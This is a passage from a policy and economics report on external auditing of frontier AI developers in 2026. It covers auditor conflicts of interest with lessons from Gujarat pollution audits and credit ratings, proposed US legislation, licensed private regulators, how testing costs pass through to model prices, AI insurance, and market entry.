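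Dependence on fees could be a bigger problem for an AI testing agency than for the FDA. Many drug companies pay the FDA's fees, but six large developers might provide nearly all of an AI agency's income, so losing one could cut its budget by a sixth. Charging fees would also require a law that makes testing compulsory. Developers currently give AISI access to their models voluntarily and pay nothing for the tests, and some might stop if each test cost them £2.2 million.

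## What happens when developers choose and pay their own auditors?

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to overlook problems. The best direct test comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where auditors hired and paid by factories falsely reported compliance 29% of the time. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their work, false reports fell by about 80%. AI developers would choose their own auditors under the White House accord and under the two most debated federal bills of 2026, although the bills differ in how closely the government would supervise those auditors.

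### How the conflict works

A developer that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict firm with a lenient one. It has a reason to do so, because a critical report may worry customers or delay a release. Audit firms want to be hired again every year, so they have a reason to be lenient. Customers usually can't tell a careful audit from a careless one, since both can end in the same short conclusion. A careless audit also costs less to produce, so an honest firm may lose business on price.

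Suppose an audit firm works for six developers and makes a profit of €400,000 a year on each, about a fifth of the fee for the whole-company audit priced earlier. It expects each client to stay for five years, so each is worth €2 million. The firm finds a serious fault at one of them. If reporting the fault brings a 50% chance of losing that client, reporting it costs the firm €1 million on average. If the firm keeps quiet and the public finds out, it loses the other five clients, worth €10 million. Keeping quiet is therefore more profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. But if a scandal would cost the firm a quarter of its other business, or €2.5 million, keeping quiet is more profitable whenever that chance is below 40%.

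A conflict of interest can affect an audit even if the auditor never lies. The auditor can agree to leave a risky part of the company out of the audit, or accept an explanation it would otherwise have questioned. Some psychological research suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

### Evaluators who depend on access

A developer can also influence an evaluator that it does not pay. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the donor-funded METR, told Axios that because companies give access to their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence helps explain the short testing periods and limited access that evaluators complain about. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may get the next model late or not at all. This pressure is weaker than it is for a paid auditor because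 donors still cover the evaluator's salaries, but they may lose interest if it can no longer test the newest models.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators get much better access, but they work beside the people they are checking. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who befriend staff over Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consulting firm, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Keeping auditors at a distance also has drawbacks. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to auditors as none, and that they need to talk to people.

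Anthropic also keeps the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what the evaluators publish. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects arguments over what to remove to be political and commercial.

Some incentives push evaluators to exaggerate danger instead. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening results about a model's abilities attract press coverage, and that developers sometimes welcome them as proof that their models are powerful. Many evaluators also share funders with groups that campaign for mandatory testing, which would bring the evaluators work. Dan Hendrycks, for example, helped draft California's failed safety bill, SB 1047, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks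 it had already reduced political support.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports.

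The audit system still worked badly. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They chose about half of the factories at random and made four changes there:

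- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

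The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, and 29% of them showed compliance when the true level was above it. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The improvement can't be explained by a switch to better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the factories assigned to them than at those under the old system.

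The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate benefit. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat visits, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If factories had kept the right to choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still have won work.

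### Which parts could carry over to AI?

| Change in Gujarat | Possible equivalent in AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator or a pooled fund picks the auditor from a list | Few firms are qualified, and some have ties to the developer |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Developers pay into a fund, which pays for the full work | Companies differ in size and complexity, so one flat fee won't suit them all |
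| Repeat checks of 20% of readings | A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests and record checks | The second team needs the same confidential access and the same version of the model |
| Pay for accuracy | A bonus when the results match the second team's | Honest testers can get different results |

The central fund is probably the easiest part to copy, and the pooled funds described in the previous section would work similarly. Repeat checks also look practical. Having a second team repeat a fifth of the whole-company audit would add about €384,000 to a fee of €1.92 million. In the example of the audit firm with six clients, a 20% chance of discovery would make honesty more profitable than keeping quiet, as long as discovery cost the firm all its other clients. If it cost the firm only a quarter of them, keeping quiet would still be more profitable.

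Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest practice to transfer to AI audits. Two people who measure the same waste water with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but the results of testing an AI model vary from run to run and depend on the tester's skill. If a second team finds a jailbreak that the first team missed, the first team may have been honest but unlucky. A bonus for matching results could also discourage auditors from trying new methods, which often reveal new faults.

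The factories in Gujarat cleaned up partly because the state could fine them or shut them down. The White House accord has no such penalties, so more honest audits might lead to less improvement at AI companies than they did at the factories.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Duflo and colleagues point to two studies from 2011 that suggest this arrangement affects the grades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and an agency that investors paid. The gap between the ratings was larger where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Different methods could explain a gap, but they are less likely to explain why it was larger in those cases.

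Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at one rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business. Later downgrades were more likely where the two teams disagreed more. The agency therefore seems to have known enough to give more accurate ratings at the time.

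After accounting scandals, governments have mostly supervised auditors more closely and let companies go on choosing them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a US board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the country's securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out. The EU has since limited how long one firm can audit a listed company. Gujarat's experience suggests that such limits do little by themselves, since its auditors were filing false reports under a three-year limit. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies instead required borrowers to pay upfront, so that an agency would get its fee whatever grade it gave.

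Fear for their reputation can restrain auditors even when clients choose them. In 2006, Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, for two months for its part in an accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. The accounting researchers Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan found that about a quarter of the firm's clients then left, and that larger and faster-growing companies were more likely to leave. Investors in Japan rarely sued auditors, so the clients probably left because the firm's reputation was damaged. The firm closed the following year. Other auditors could see that a scandal might drive away their clients, but that risk had not stopped ChuoAoyama from approving Kanebo's accounts.

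Reputation can discipline AI auditors only if the public finds out about bad audits and clients can switch to another auditor. False accounts are usually discovered when the company runs out of money, but a poor safety audit may never be discovered if the danger it missed doesn't materialise. Developers that want a better auditor also have few to choose from.

### Who offers audits in late 2026?

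Three groups are competing for the work. Specialist evaluators such as METR know the most about testing models for dangerous abilities. Accounting and consulting firms have far more staff and long experience checking how companies are run. Certification and assessment firms, such as UL Solutions, Schellman and A-LIGN, already check products or computer security against published standards.

Large consulting firms seem to be gaining the most, judging by the sums disclosed. The planned investment in Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is many times larger than the donations METR announced in August. Accounting firms are also moving towards the market. EY has advised company boards on the White House Accord in Duggan (2026), *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has partnered with AIUC, which runs a certification scheme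 for AI agents. Their joint offering combines a standard accountants' report on a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

The accord may especially help accounting and certification firms, because auditors under it assess a company's controls, which is close to what these firms already do. But someone who is good at checking records may not know how to get dangerous biology advice out of a model. Large firms may therefore win the contracts and hire specialists for the technical parts.

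Few people can do the whole job. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert in every role on the team that built the model, because nobody else can audit that role properly. All six companies in the accord face the same deadline for hiring an auditor. If six whole-company audits ran at the same time with ten auditors each, they would need 60 people for 12 weeks, a large share of the technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute.

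Because auditors are scarce, a developer that dismisses a strict one may struggle to find another, which makes it easier for the auditor to be honest. But there are also very few large developers, and an auditor with three clients that pay it equally would lose a third of its income if one left. A big consulting firm could survive that loss more easily, but it may also sell the developer other services or, like Accenture, use the developer's products heavily.

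### What accreditation would do

Accreditation means that an official or professional body checks an auditor's skills, methods and independence. This helps customers judge auditors when they can't assess the work themselves. It also protects careful firms from cheap competitors that skip most of the work, as some auditors did in Gujarat.

Some firms that sell audits have called for rules on auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN calls for rules to stop undercutting. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside checks on auditors' quality. Her company already sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably meet such rules more easily than a new competitor. Established firms therefore have an interest in how strict the rules are, though this doesn't invalidate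 the case for accreditation.

Accreditation is partly a fixed cost, so it adds most to the cost of each audit at firms that do few of them. Suppose it costs a firm €500,000 a year in staff time, fees and insurance. That adds €25,000 to each audit for a firm that does 20 a year, but €250,000 for a firm that does two. A nonprofit with excellent researchers and few clients might stop auditing. NTIA's *Ecosystem requirements* warns that credentials that are too strict, or that too few bodies control, could artificially limit the supply of evaluators. It suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality.

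Independence rules can limit the supply of auditors too. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. A rule that barred anyone who had worked for a developer in the past five years would remove a source of bias, but also much of the available expertise. A narrower rule could bar people only from auditing a former employer or a company whose shares they own.

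### The accord and the two bills

The table compares the accord with two federal proposals. Anthropic wrote one and shared it with congressional offices before it leaked in October 2026. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the other, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July.

| | White House accord | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company | The company |
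| Who may do the work? | Not defined | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | For the largest developers, organisations with a government licence |
| May pay depend on the result? | Not specified | No | No for the yearly compliance audit; rules on conflicts of interest would cover licensed organisations |

Most of the dispute over the accord is about what it leaves undefined. Desai points out that two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor could even assess controls it had helped to design.

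The accord does have the advantage of speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while the FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers at least a year after the government licensed the first organisation able to do the work. A developer that chooses its own auditor can also pick one it trusts with its secrets, and so may show it more.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would make outside evaluation compulsory. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A developer therefore couldn't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it could still hire a different evaluator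 the next year.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the draft bill for letting evaluators certify themselves and for never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts in the article that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Audit prices in Gujarat support this prediction, even though auditors there needed a certificate from the regulator.

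Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put some of the company's existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic has promised to revise the part that overrides state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that a draft like this can become the starting point for negotiations, so what it leaves out still matters.

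The FRONTIER Act would create two levels of outside checking. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, but the auditor would not need a licence. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". It would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate and report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

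Several parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) would make leniency riskier. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The audit firm in the earlier example would lose all six clients along with its licence, so honesty would be more profitable even if the chance of discovery were modest. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeat visits in Gujarat, except that these checks would not be random or routine.

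The bill also removes a reason for licensed organisations to be careful. Victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, small organisations might be unable to buy insurance against a disaster that costs billions. But the threat of losing the licence would then have to provide most of the deterrence that lawsuits provide in other industries.

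The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many licensed organisations exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

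### Licensed private regulators

The FRONTIER Act's licences resemble an older, broader proposal by Hadfield and Clark (2023). In *Regulatory Markets*, they propose that governments set the results they want, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could write detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise them. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that regularly samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark think competition would lead regulators to invest in better methods than a government could develop. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

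The main objection is that regulators would compete for clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark would guard against this by licensing regulators, who would have to show the government that they were achieving the required results. Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of licensing, similarly defends the FRONTIER Act by arguing that the government can remove organisations whose work fails in practice.

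This safeguard works best when bad results are common enough to count. A government could compare two bank regulators by how much fraud their clients let through each year, but AI catastrophes are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient regulator's clients have a 3% chance. After five years, the strict regulator would have a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one an 86% chance. The government would probably see two clean records and be unable to tell which regulator was lenient, so it would have to inspect the regulators' work directly.

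How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which regulators compete for AI companies and the government sets the regulators' rewards. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies adjust to how hard their regulator looks and the regulator then has little reason to improve its methods. It works better in the model to pay regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The government can do this only if it has the skill to check some of the work itself.

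Governments could also do the most sensitive work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies tended to be more involved where accidents could badly harm outsiders, risks were uncertain and auditors needed secret information. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it, while private auditors do most of this for radio devices. The paper does not measure how well the work is done.

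Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could check a company's management and security under public supervision, with a pool of auditors appointed according to their expertise. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

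## Do testing costs raise the price of AI models?

Testing a model once before release should not change its price in the short run, because the cost is the same however much the developer sells. A cost that recurs with every use, such as running a filter on each conversation, does raise the price, and customers bear more of it when several developers compete. Even a one-off cost can raise prices later if it drives developers out of the market. Developers may also recover some of the cost of testing, because customers will pay more for a model they trust. Insurance discounts for audited AI would also offset the cost, but they are still mostly a proposal.

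### One-off costs and costs per use

Suppose a developer has no close competitor. It sells nothing at $25 per million tokens, and each $1 cut in price adds a trillion tokens to its monthly sales. Serving a million tokens costs it $5. The table shows its monthly profit before and after it pays $3 million for a test, roughly the price of the whole-company audit described earlier.

| Price per million tokens | Monthly sales (trillion tokens) | Profit without the test | Profit with the test |
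|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | 11 | $99 million | $96 million |
| $15 | 10 | $100 million | $97 million |
| $16 | 9 | $99 million | $96 million |

The test lowers profit by $3 million at every price in the table, so $15 is still the most profitable price. If the developer could have earned more by charging $16, it would already have been charging that.

A filter on every conversation, by contrast, adds to the cost of serving the model. If the filter used 20% as much computing power as the model itself, like OpenAI's monitoring of its research models, serving a million tokens would cost $6 instead of $5. The developer's most profitable price would then rise from $15 to $15.50, passing on half of the increase. Passing on the full dollar would lose it too many profitable sales.

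With a straight demand line, the general formula for *n* equal competitors that each choose how much to sell is:

*price = (a + n × c) ÷ (n + 1)*

Here *a* is the price at which nobody buys ($25) and *c* is the cost of serving one more unit. When *c* rises by $1, the price rises by *n*/(*n* + 1) dollars. This fraction is the pass-through, the share of a cost increase that sellers pass on to customers.

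| Number of sellers | Price when serving costs $5 | Price when serving costs $6 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.00 | $15.50 | 50% |
| 2 | $11.67 | $12.33 | 67% |
| 4 | $9.00 | $9.80 | 80% |
| 9 | $7.00 | $7.90 | 90% |

A single seller has a wide margin and can absorb part of the cost increase. Nine competing sellers have thin margins, so their price has to follow their costs closely. Customers still pay much less with nine sellers ($7.90) than with one ($15.50).

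These percentages assume that customers see the models as interchangeable. If they see them as only partly so, competition is weaker and sellers pass on less of the cost. The demand curves for such products in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) imply that four sellers would pass on 71% instead of 80% if their products were halfway between unrelated and identical. The shape of demand matters even more. If every 1% rise in price cut sales by 2%, a single seller would charge twice its marginal cost, so an extra dollar of marginal cost would add $2 to the price.

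Most of the costs in the earlier sections, including evaluations, legal documents and yearly audits, are fixed in this sense. A levy on revenue is an exception because it grows with sales, but the 0.05% levy discussed earlier would raise the single seller's price by only about an eighth of a cent.

### How a fixed cost can raise prices later

In the market with four sellers and a price of $9, each seller earns $16 million a month before fixed costs. If research and staff cost each seller $14 million a month, each makes a profit of $2 million. A new law then requires each seller to spend $3 million a month on testing. The price stays at $9, but each seller now loses $1 million a month, and eventually one leaves the market.

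The three remaining sellers charge $10, and each makes a profit of $8 million a month after paying for its tests. Customers pay an extra $15 million a month for the 15 trillion tokens they still buy. Testing accounts for only $9 million of that increase, and the other $6 million comes from weaker competition.

This example depends on a very large testing bill, equal to about a dozen whole-company audits a year, and on sellers that were already barely profitable. Neither condition applies to the largest developers. Smaller developers are more exposed to testing costs, and the next section covers how many firms a market can support.

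### When safety makes a model worth more

In the examples so far, testing has only cost money. Tsoy's model also includes the benefit to the companies that buy access to a model and suffer when it makes mistakes. One provider sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. The model has four steps:

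1. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. It negotiates an access fee with each company separately.
3. Each company decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The companies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

A company's cost for each unit it sells, including the cost of accidents, is:

*unit cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β*

In this formula, *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* sets the size of the avoidable accident costs. The provider collects *n* examples and the company adds *k*. The avoidable accident costs fall as a power of the total, so if *β* is 1, doubling that total halves them. The provider's general data suits each company less well than the company's own, so *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, 400 of the provider's examples are worth only 20 of the company's.

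Tsoy finds that each company adds data until it reaches a target, beyond which another example costs more than it saves. Suppose there are four companies and the target is 100. An example costs the provider $1 and a company $20, and bargaining over a flat subscription fee splits the gains equally. Only the ratios of the dollar amounts matter. The table shows the results for three levels of provider investment.

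| Examples from the provider | Worth to each company | Examples each company adds | Total spending on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 80 | $6,800 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 60 | $6,400 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 20 | $8,000 |

The provider would choose 400, although 1,600 would be cheapest for the industry. Going from 400 to 1,600 costs the provider $1,200 and saves the companies $1,600, but its fees rise by only half of that saving, or $800. The companies could together pay for the extra work, but they don't because each negotiates alone and only after the provider has invested. The chatbots are equally safe in every row, so the provider's underinvestment wastes money here without reducing safety. In a market with many more companies, the provider may do all the safety work itself, and its choice then determines how safe the chatbots are.

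The fee covers the provider's running costs plus a share of what each company gains from the model. It does not include what the provider has already spent on testing and other safety work, which is a fixed cost, but that work can still raise the fee by making the model more valuable to the companies. Tsoy also finds that if the law moved existing accident costs from the companies to the provider, the provider would recover them through higher fees, and neither profits nor safety investment would change.

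Competition raises safety investment, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The industry gains nothing when sales move from one company to another. With four companies whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, each aims for about 41% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit (if *β* is 1). That is still about 6% less than would be best if consumers' gains from lower prices were also counted. More competitors can also weaken the incentive, because each company then sells less and has less to protect. Going from two companies to four lowers each one's target by about an eighth.

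A minimum standard never lowers safety in this model, but its effect on profits depends on how strict it is. If the law required 1,600 examples from the provider, the industry as a whole would save $400, but the provider would lose $400. At 6,400 examples, the industry would lose $1,200 and the provider $3,600, which might drive the provider out of the market. A standard for the companies has no effect if it is below their target of 100. At 120, each of the four companies would spend $400 more on data and get back only about $167, because all of them would improve together and none would win sales from the others.

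Tsoy models safety investment in general, of which testing is only one part. The model treats red-teaming as one way of collecting safety data and assumes that the regulator's audits always work. It covers frequent, smaller errors that more data can reduce, but not catastrophic risk, so it is little help in judging whether a developer will pay enough to find out if its AI could help someone make a pathogen. It also assumes that the companies are alike and that access to AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest.

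### When a weak safety rule backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how companies invest in AI safety. In the simplest version, a developer builds a general model and makes it safe to some degree, then one specialist company adapts it and can make it safer. Revenue is proportional to the safety of the final product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

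The table works through their numerical example for the case where the two sides split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety the specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and final product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

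The rule in the second row sets a minimum of 0.49, slightly less safety than the two sides would have provided without it. The developer can then stop work, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 alone or sell nothing, and final safety falls slightly. With the same equal split, any minimum from just above 0.375 up to 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would lower it by 24%.

In the third row, rules for both sides double the safety of the product and raise both profits by a third. Each side gains from a rule it would not follow alone, as in the race between two companies described earlier. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

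Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. With quadratic costs and no rule, Laufer's specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so a developer that does less lowers both the product's safety and its own revenue. Once there is a rule, the specialist has to fill the gap. Tsoy's companies pay the same for every example and fill any gap up to their target even without a rule, so a weak rule changes nothing. The timing of the negotiation also matters, because Laufer's two sides agree on revenue shares before anyone invests, while Tsoy's provider negotiates afterwards and can charge its customers for some of the work it has saved them.

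Which economic model fits better probably depends on whether companies that adapt an AI model would fix its faults without being told to. A bank that pays for its own accidents might fix them, while a start-up might run one standard round of checks and stop. The risk that Laufer and colleagues describe is greatest under a weak rule that binds only the companies adapting the model. The EU's AI Act has rules for both the companies that develop a model and those that adapt it, although most of the rules for high-risk uses are still to come.

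### Would customers pay for an audit?

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a bank would pay $10 million a year for a model it knew was carefully tested and $4 million for a carelessly tested one. If half the models on sale are of each kind and the bank can't tell them apart, it will pay at most the average, $7 million. A careful developer that spends $8 million to serve the bank would lose money at that price and leave the market. Only careless developers would remain, and the bank would then pay at most $4 million.

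An audit that reliably distinguished careful developers from careless ones would let the careful developer charge $10 million and make $2 million on each such customer, so two customers would more than cover a $3 million audit. Lenient auditors would reduce that profit. If careless developers also apply for the audit and 30% of them pass, the certificate is worth about $8.6 million to the bank, and the careful developer needs five customers to pay for the audit. If half the careless developers pass, the bank will pay only $8 million, the careful developer makes nothing on each sale, and the audit never pays for itself.

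A developer may also do no more than a certificate requires. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a seller that must meet a visible requirement, such as a set of documents, before a customer will buy. The seller does just enough to meet it, then makes the system only as safe as the risk of penalties justifies. A customer that can't easily switch suppliers has little reason to keep checking, which lowers that risk. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 37%. It falls to 27% when switching is easier, and to zero when a strong independent audit is added. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes an audit that at least doubles the seller's exposure to penalties. A purchasing rule that requires only paperwork would not have this effect.

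There is little direct evidence that audits win customers for AI developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. Some of them might buy sooner if they trusted the product, but the survey doesn't show that an audit would persuade them. Governments could create demand directly by requiring audits of the frontier AI they buy. Brundage and colleagues recommended this in January 2026, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

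Audits could also replace some of the checks that customers now do themselves. If 50 companies each spend $100,000 examining the same model, they spend $5 million in total. Suppose a $3 million audit means each company only has to spend $20,000 checking its own use of the model. Together the customers save $4 million, which is more than the audit costs. But if the developer pays for the audit and can recover only half of that saving through higher prices, as in the example of Tsoy's model, it gets back $2 million and loses $1 million overall. With 100 customers, it would gain $1 million.

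Certified agents always need some further checking, because their risk depends on how they are used. Trout and colleagues point out that a certified agent that trades for a brokerage is far riskier than one that summarises documents inside a law firm.

### Could cheaper insurance cover the cost?

Insurers have paid for product testing before. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing a new kind of fire. The laboratory tested products and certified the ones that met its standards. Insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to look for its mark even though the law did not require it, and later safety codes required certified products for some uses.

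AI insurance is at a much earlier stage, and many insurers are pulling back. Most cover for AI accidents is still "silent", meaning it comes from older policies that never mention AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which writes policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to Trout and colleagues, several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. By November, Lucas (2026) was warning brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help build a sound market.

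A smaller group of insurers has begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 such products and extensions. Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against models that become less accurate over time, and Armilla launched liability cover backed by the Lloyd's market in April 2025. The list is based on public descriptions, many of them marketing, so it doesn't show which claims insurers would pay. *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) finds that dedicated policies are becoming more common but that much of the risk still falls under older kinds of cover. Trout and colleagues put the highest limit on a dedicated policy at $50 million and describe the products as expensive and often narrow.

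They want insurers to use test results and audits to set premiums, and cite two precedents from outside AI. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% to companies with excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose certification scheme would gain customers if insurers rewarded certificates. The report discloses this conflict of interest.

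If a developer bought $50 million of insurance at a premium of 5%, or $2.5 million a year, a 25% discount would save it $625,000, about a fifth of the cost of a $3 million audit. Even a 40% discount would save only $1 million. A discount would pay for more of the check at a company that uses AI and needs a simpler one. A 25% discount on a $250,000 premium would save $62,500, close to the top of the range given earlier for a first management-system audit (€32,550 to €65,100).

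Insurers may also ask for fewer audits than would be worthwhile. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models insurance for companies that need to keep skilled people able to take over from AI. In that model, an insurer's audit also shows others that a client is competent, but the insurer earns nothing from this and so audits too little. It would audit more if it could publish its standard and charge for the certificate. Insurance for tested AI models could have the same problem, because a developer could show an insurer's favourable audit to all its customers.

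Insurers least want to cover the losses that auditing a frontier developer could do most to prevent. Three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through developers' services, so one fault could cause claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers might absorb one very large loss but cannot easily price a model provider's mistake that affects many clients together. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. A hospital whose policy had this exclusion would get no discount for choosing a well-audited developer's model, because its insurer would not pay for that model's failures. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could set up a mutual insurer, owned by its members. Each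 member would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a financial reason to insist on good audits.

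## Do testing costs keep smaller developers out?

Testing costs of a few million dollars a year are unlikely to keep a company out of frontier AI, where training already costs far more, but they could drive out many small companies that adapt existing models. Evidence from European privacy law and American audit rules suggests that fixed compliance costs burden small firms most, although researchers disagree about how many firms these rules drove out. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but an exemption can discourage them from growing and leave some capable models untested. Critics accuse large developers of backing safety rules to hinder rivals, but the 2026 bills offer mixed evidence for this.

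### How many firms a market can support

In the previous section's market, four equal sellers of identical models each earned $16 million a month before fixed costs. For any number of sellers *n*, the formula is:

*earnings per firm = S ÷ (n + 1)²*

Here *S* measures the size of the market and equals four times what a single seller would earn before fixed costs, so it was $400 million a month in that example. Tsoy's model of competing AI companies gives the same formula when the companies have equal costs and identical products.

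A firm enters if it expects to cover its fixed cost, *F*. Firms therefore keep entering while:

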